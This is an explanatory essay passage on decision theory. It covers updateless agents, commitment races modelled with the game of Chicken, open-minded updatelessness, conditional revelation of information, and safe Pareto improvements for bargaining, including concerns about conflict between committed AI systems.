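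Other philosophers judge whether an act is rational by assessing the disposition behind it. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory takes a similar approach, and Schwarz points out that functional decision theory closely resembles both proposals. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments of this kind, which first assess ways of deliberating and then defend acting on a beneficial one, even against one's preferences.

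It may be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. The disposition's benefits give you a reason to acquire it, but once you have received them, or missed them for good, you need some further reason to act on it. Gauthier's supporters could reply that if you abandon a disposition whenever following it would leave you worse off, you never had the disposition that brought the benefits. This is true, but it shows only that you can't have the disposition without the act, which MacAskill accepts.

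Assessing dispositions by an agent's present probabilities also doesn't cover every case that updatelessness does. Schmied makes this point against Global CDT in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, using counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, she gives heads no weight, whether she is assessing the act of paying or the disposition to pay. An updateless agent still gives heads the weight she gave it before she knew.

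Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. A vengeful or proud person may prefer ruin to giving in, which makes it rational for her to refuse a blackmailer. She needs no contract, and the same preference protects her against blackmailers she never imagined. It won't earn her a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

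Whether followers of functional decision theory end up richer, as its proponents often say, depends on which people we compare. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better if we also count how often people are blackmailed. Schwarz adds that somebody could set out to punish followers of functional decision theory, in which case an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows it.

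Defenders of updatelessness must therefore accept that a rational agent will sometimes harm herself for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't happen, or even one that could never have happened. They also have to say which prior she should use and which links between her policy and the world should count.

Critics of updatelessness must accept that a rational agent may wish she were irrational, and that nothing can help her if nobody bound her in time. Either side could sensibly install a machine to take the left box in Bomb before the predictor ran the simulation. They disagree about what the agent should do if she has no machine and can see the bomb.

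## Do updateless agents still have reason to avoid information?

Being updateless doesn't help Player 2 in Osborne's game if Player 1 can't read her policy. If somebody offers in front of Player 1 to tell her the state, she should still refuse, just as an ordinary player should.

Even a readable policy protects her only if Player 1 responds to it. He may be able to commit too, and then he would prefer that she respond to his commitment.

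### A race to commit

Alice and Bob drive straight at each other in a game of Chicken. If both swerve, they get 0 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each.

Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it. He now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she gets 1. But Bob could do the same to her, and once she had seen his wheel on the road, her best reply would be to swerve. She would therefore rather commit before she finds out what he has done, and he reasons the same way. People who study conflict between artificial agents call this a commitment race.

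Suppose Alice must decide without looking. Let q be the probability that Bob has already committed to going straight, and assume that he will swerve if he hasn't. Alice's expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q if she commits and −q if she swerves, so committing is better only if q is below 0.1.

If Alice and Bob both put q at 0.05, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from swerving, so both throw out their steering wheels and get −10. Their calculations were correct, but each was too optimistic about the other.

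Committing or not committing has the same payoffs as going straight or swerving, so drivers who can commit are still playing Chicken, only earlier. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each commits one time in ten and expects a payoff of −0.1, the same as in the corresponding equilibrium when neither can commit.

Suppose Alice can check what Bob has done before she decides. If checking doesn't affect him, it helps her, because she can swerve if he has committed and commit if he hasn't. This is worth 1 − 2q, or 0.9 when q is 0.05. But if Bob knows that she will check and swerve if he has committed, he will commit, and she will get −1. Checking leaves her worse off than committing without checking if it makes Bob more than 5.5 times as likely to commit. She could check safely if she had already bound herself to go straight whatever she saw, but she would have to bind herself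 without the information.

Working out what another agent will do can be as dangerous as observing it. If Alice thinks about Bob carefully enough to work out that he will go straight, she is in the same position as if she had seen his steering wheel on the road. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that fears committing second has a reason to do it early, when it still knows little about whom it will meet.

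The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes such a case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. They could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other side's commitment turns out to be incompatible. But a rival that knows about this exception can exploit it by demanding a lot, so each may prefer a commitment without exceptions.

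This can happen even if neither party is greedy. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have gained, which comes to $66.67 for Alice and $33.33 for Bob. If Alice has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, they will claim $116.67 between them. If both have also committed to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share by their own standard, each will punish the other.

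### Which news to act on

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because she can learn a fact and leave it out of her decision. For every fact, though, she has to decide in advance whether her act will depend on it. If it does, she can fit her act to the circumstances, but anyone who foresees how she will respond can use the fact to steer her.

If an agent learns everything first and then chooses what to use, others can influence her choice whenever it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't depend on that, she has in effect made the choice beforehand.

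Her prior affects how she should make it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show this with another version of Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly, so he goes straight if she would give way and swerves if she would go straight regardless. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever her policy is.

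If Alice's policy is to give way, both kinds of predictor go straight and she gets −1. If her policy is to go straight regardless, she gets 1 from a normal predictor and −10 from a crazy one. With probability p that he is crazy, going straight is worth 1 − 11p, which beats −1 if p is below 2/11, or about 18%. (Macé and colleagues use slightly different payoffs, which put the threshold at 10%.)

An ordinary agent who sees the predictor go straight would take this as a sign that he is crazy, and would swerve. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that was best given her original estimate of p. If p was 5%, she ignores what she sees, and if it was 30%, she responds to it. No general rule about when to respond to information can replace that estimate, and two updateless agents who start with different estimates may follow conflicting policies.

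### Would able reasoners race?

One reply is that a race to commit first requires people who give in to anyone who looks committed, and that good reasoners wouldn't give in so reliably. Suppose you must agree with someone on how to divide $10, and you think $5 each is fair. He has committed to demanding $6, and you both get nothing if you refuse. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing from the demand, however early he made it. You still accept most of the time, so you also avoid a permanent feud.

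The same idea works in Chicken. If Bob goes straight, Alice can go straight too slightly more than one time in eleven. His expected payoff is then slightly below the 0 he would get if they both swerved. If he can read her policy and cares about the odds, he will swerve, and she will get 0 instead of −1. If he is stubborn and goes straight anyway, she expects about −1.82, compared with −1 from always giving way. Her policy is therefore better than always giving way if fewer than about 55% of drivers are stubborn. She still needs a prior on how many are stubborn, though a rough one may do.

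This is a good answer to a bully, but less helpful against someone who sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share. He won't lower his demand, so one time in six neither of you will get anything, which is much better than certain conflict but still a loss. Nobody seems to have turned the idea into a general decision theory that covers cases without an obvious fair division.

Highly intelligent artificial agents may find a solution that we haven't, as some people expect, but the problem gets harder as the other side gets more intelligent. Similarly, improving at Go helps a player beat a given opponent but not a copy of herself, because the copy improves too.

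Another reply is that updateless agents should never be in a commitment race. Agents race because they fear what they might learn about one another's commitments, but an updateless agent can always do what she would have done in ignorance. If she calculates that a piece of information would hurt her, she has a bad plan for using it and should change the plan.

If Alice and Bob are both updateless and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is committed, they can indeed watch each other without fear. But if each has adopted a policy of going straight whatever happens, each will see the other's steering wheel on the road and keep going. They crash because both underestimated how likely the other was to commit, and their policies don't let them correct the mistake.

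The reply also assumes that the agent has already worked out her best policy. To do that she must think about Bob, and she has to decide how far to think about him before she has a policy for using what she finds. Each driver may believe that thinking less about the other will make the other more likely to yield. They may believe this even if calculating a decision only reveals what it was always going to be, so that neither can really commit first, because neither knows the result beforehand.

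Alice could also protect herself by wearing a blindfold. Bob gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if he knows that she can't see it. If Alice is updateless and Bob can read her policy, the blindfold adds nothing, because she could ignore the wheel anyway. If he can see the blindfold but not her policy, she has a reason to wear it, the same reason Player 2 has to refuse the tip in front of Player 1. But if Bob wears a blindfold as well, neither can influence the other, and they are playing ordinary Chicken again.

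### Ignoring only some things

An agent can ignore some kinds of information and act on the rest, which is called partial updatelessness. If she might learn three facts, there are eight sets of facts she could decide to ignore, from none of them to all three.

One suggestion, already mentioned for the digit of pi, is to ignore observations where the prior recommends it, but always act on the results of calculation. An agent who does this never has a reason to stop thinking, so a race can't push her into a hasty commitment. But if she calculates that Bob will go straight, she will swerve. Bob may ignore the results of his own calculations and count on her to act on hers. The suggestion works well if other agents follow the same policy, or if she can tolerate losing to those who don't.

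She could also put off thinking about certain subjects. For example, she might study the world in general for a long time before she considers what aggressive rivals might do. This assumes she can tell which subjects are safe without thinking about them in detail.

Another kind of compromise puts a time limit on updatelessness. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, he would have brought $10,000 every week. Each payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the original prior, so a fully updateless agent keeps paying forever. An agent with a time limit might pay for a year and then accept how the coin landed.

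The argument for a limit is that agents have to learn what kind of world they live in. A prior broad enough to learn from will include many strange possibilities, and an agent who never updates may keep making sacrifices for them long after finding out they are false. Critics respond that an agent with a time limit would want to remove it at the start, because her prior implies that it will lose her money. That is true, but it matters only if she has good reason to trust her first prior over her later beliefs. The time limit assumes she doesn't, and she still has to decide how long the limit should be.

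### When a new possibility comes to mind

Alice may also fail to think of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. Suppose it has never occurred to her that a predictor might be crazy. She decides to go straight whatever happens, confident that he will foresee this and swerve. Then he goes straight, and she considers for the first time that he might be crazy.

Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if she ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan. A closed-minded Alice goes straight and crashes. They propose open-minded updatelessness instead, in which Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior, among those consistent with her past actions.

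The predictor's move prompts her to consider that he might be crazy, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that he is, whereas ordinary updating would. If she decides that she should have given crazy and normal predictors equal probability, going straight was worth 1 − 11 × 0.5 = −4.5 from the start. Swerving was worth −1, so she swerves.

If a normal predictor foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he will go straight. He then gets 1 instead of −1, and she gets −1 instead of 1. Becoming aware that the predictor might be crazy has hurt her, at least if he is normal.

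Macé and colleagues also define a version that does not revise its policy when doing so would let somebody exploit it. Alice would then go straight, but she would expect −4.5 by her revised prior. They show that no version can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer the one that is best by the prior. This seems right in the example. Alice's narrower view protected her from normal predictors but left her exposed to crazy ones, and someone who had always known about crazy predictors and given them the same probability would have given way too.

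The proposal doesn't end the race. If others can affect which possibilities she thinks of, they have a reason to raise the ones that will make her yield, and she has a reason to avoid hearing about them. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to make herself closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and so is a more effective commitment. They also assume a method for setting priors over whatever the agent is aware of, and leave uncertainty about logic and mathematics for later work.

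### Sharing a secret on conditions

In the examples so far, the danger came from learning about someone else's commitment. An agent may also have private information that would help both sides if she could share it safely. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents who can commit to revealing such information only to those who have made suitable commitments themselves.

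They adapt an example about a war. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and the two countries fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong army wins 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, and each country loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong Country 2 expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.1, so those are the smallest offers they will accept.

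If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is equally likely to be weak or strong, it does best by offering 0.1. A weak opponent accepts, which leaves Country 1 with 0.9. A strong one fights, and Country 1 gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The average is 0.5, whereas an offer of 0.7 would avoid war but leave Country 1 with only 0.3. War therefore breaks out whenever Country 2 is strong, even though both countries would be better off if they agreed on a division that reflected its strength.

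A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would raise Country 1's payoff by 0.2 and lower Country 2's by 0.4, while an attack on the wrong place would lower Country 1's payoff by 0.3. Country 1 won't attack if it has to guess, but it will if the inspectors report the weak point. Country 2 would then get 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

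Country 1 is in a position much like Player 2's. It would be better off if it couldn't learn the weak point, because Country 2 could then let inspectors in. Committing to ignore what it learned would work equally well. Country 2 could promise to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself not to attack and to offer 0.8 to a strong opponent. Both countries would then gain 0.1 compared with war.

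In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other parties' devices. If they are all ones it is set to accept, it reveals its owner's information and carries out the agreed act. If one isn't, it helps to punish that device's owner and withholds the information from them, because the punishment may work only on someone who remains uncertain.

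They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every party at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it, including outcomes where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Being able to prove what they know is often enough to make people reveal everything, but it fails in the war example because the proof reveals too much.

The result requires that the parties can verify one another's secrets and inspect one another's devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical, and that parties may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that everyone starts with the same prior, which the two optimistic drivers lacked.

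Even with a common prior, the devices can sustain many different outcomes, and each party may submit a device for the outcome it prefers. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will reach "unsolved and arguably unsolvable".

### Changing the race itself

Alice and Bob would have less to fear if they could withdraw their commitments for a short time after making them. In one proposal, agents publish their commitments on a shared register, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. Before the delay ends, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who committed later, may make his decision depend on the other's, so he can withdraw if Alice doesn't. This works only if the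 agents can't make equally credible commitments elsewhere.

Other researchers try to make the crash less harmful without predicting who will yield. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether people who send representatives to play a game can all benefit, without assuming probabilities for how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them do better, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries could agree to bargain as before but, if bargaining fails, to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

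Suppose Alice and Bob make their cars safer, so that each loses 2 instead of 10 in a crash. If each still goes straight one time in ten, as in the equilibrium above, their expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02. But if they know that a crash is milder, going straight becomes more attractive. In the new equilibrium, each goes straight half the time, and their expected payoff falls to −0.5. They benefit from the safer cars only if they drive as though the cars were as dangerous as before.

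The milder crash therefore leads to an information loss unless the drivers can commit to ignoring that the crash is milder. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this problem using the term "participation independence", which means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement. Each side can then join without giving the other a reason to demand more.

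Existing results on when agents would choose to join assume that the agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. The results also assume that agents hold certain beliefs about how those who refuse to join will bargain. The Center plans to find out which of these assumptions it can relax.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider other kinds of commitment. In one, the players commit to playing a substitute game first and letting its outcome determine how they play the real one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally easy in some cases and hard in others.

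All these arrangements work only if the parties are free to accept them. The Center worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will make crude commitments that rule out such arrangements. A driver who has bound herself to go straight and to accept no substitute for a real crash can't benefit from a safer alternative, even if she learns about it in time.
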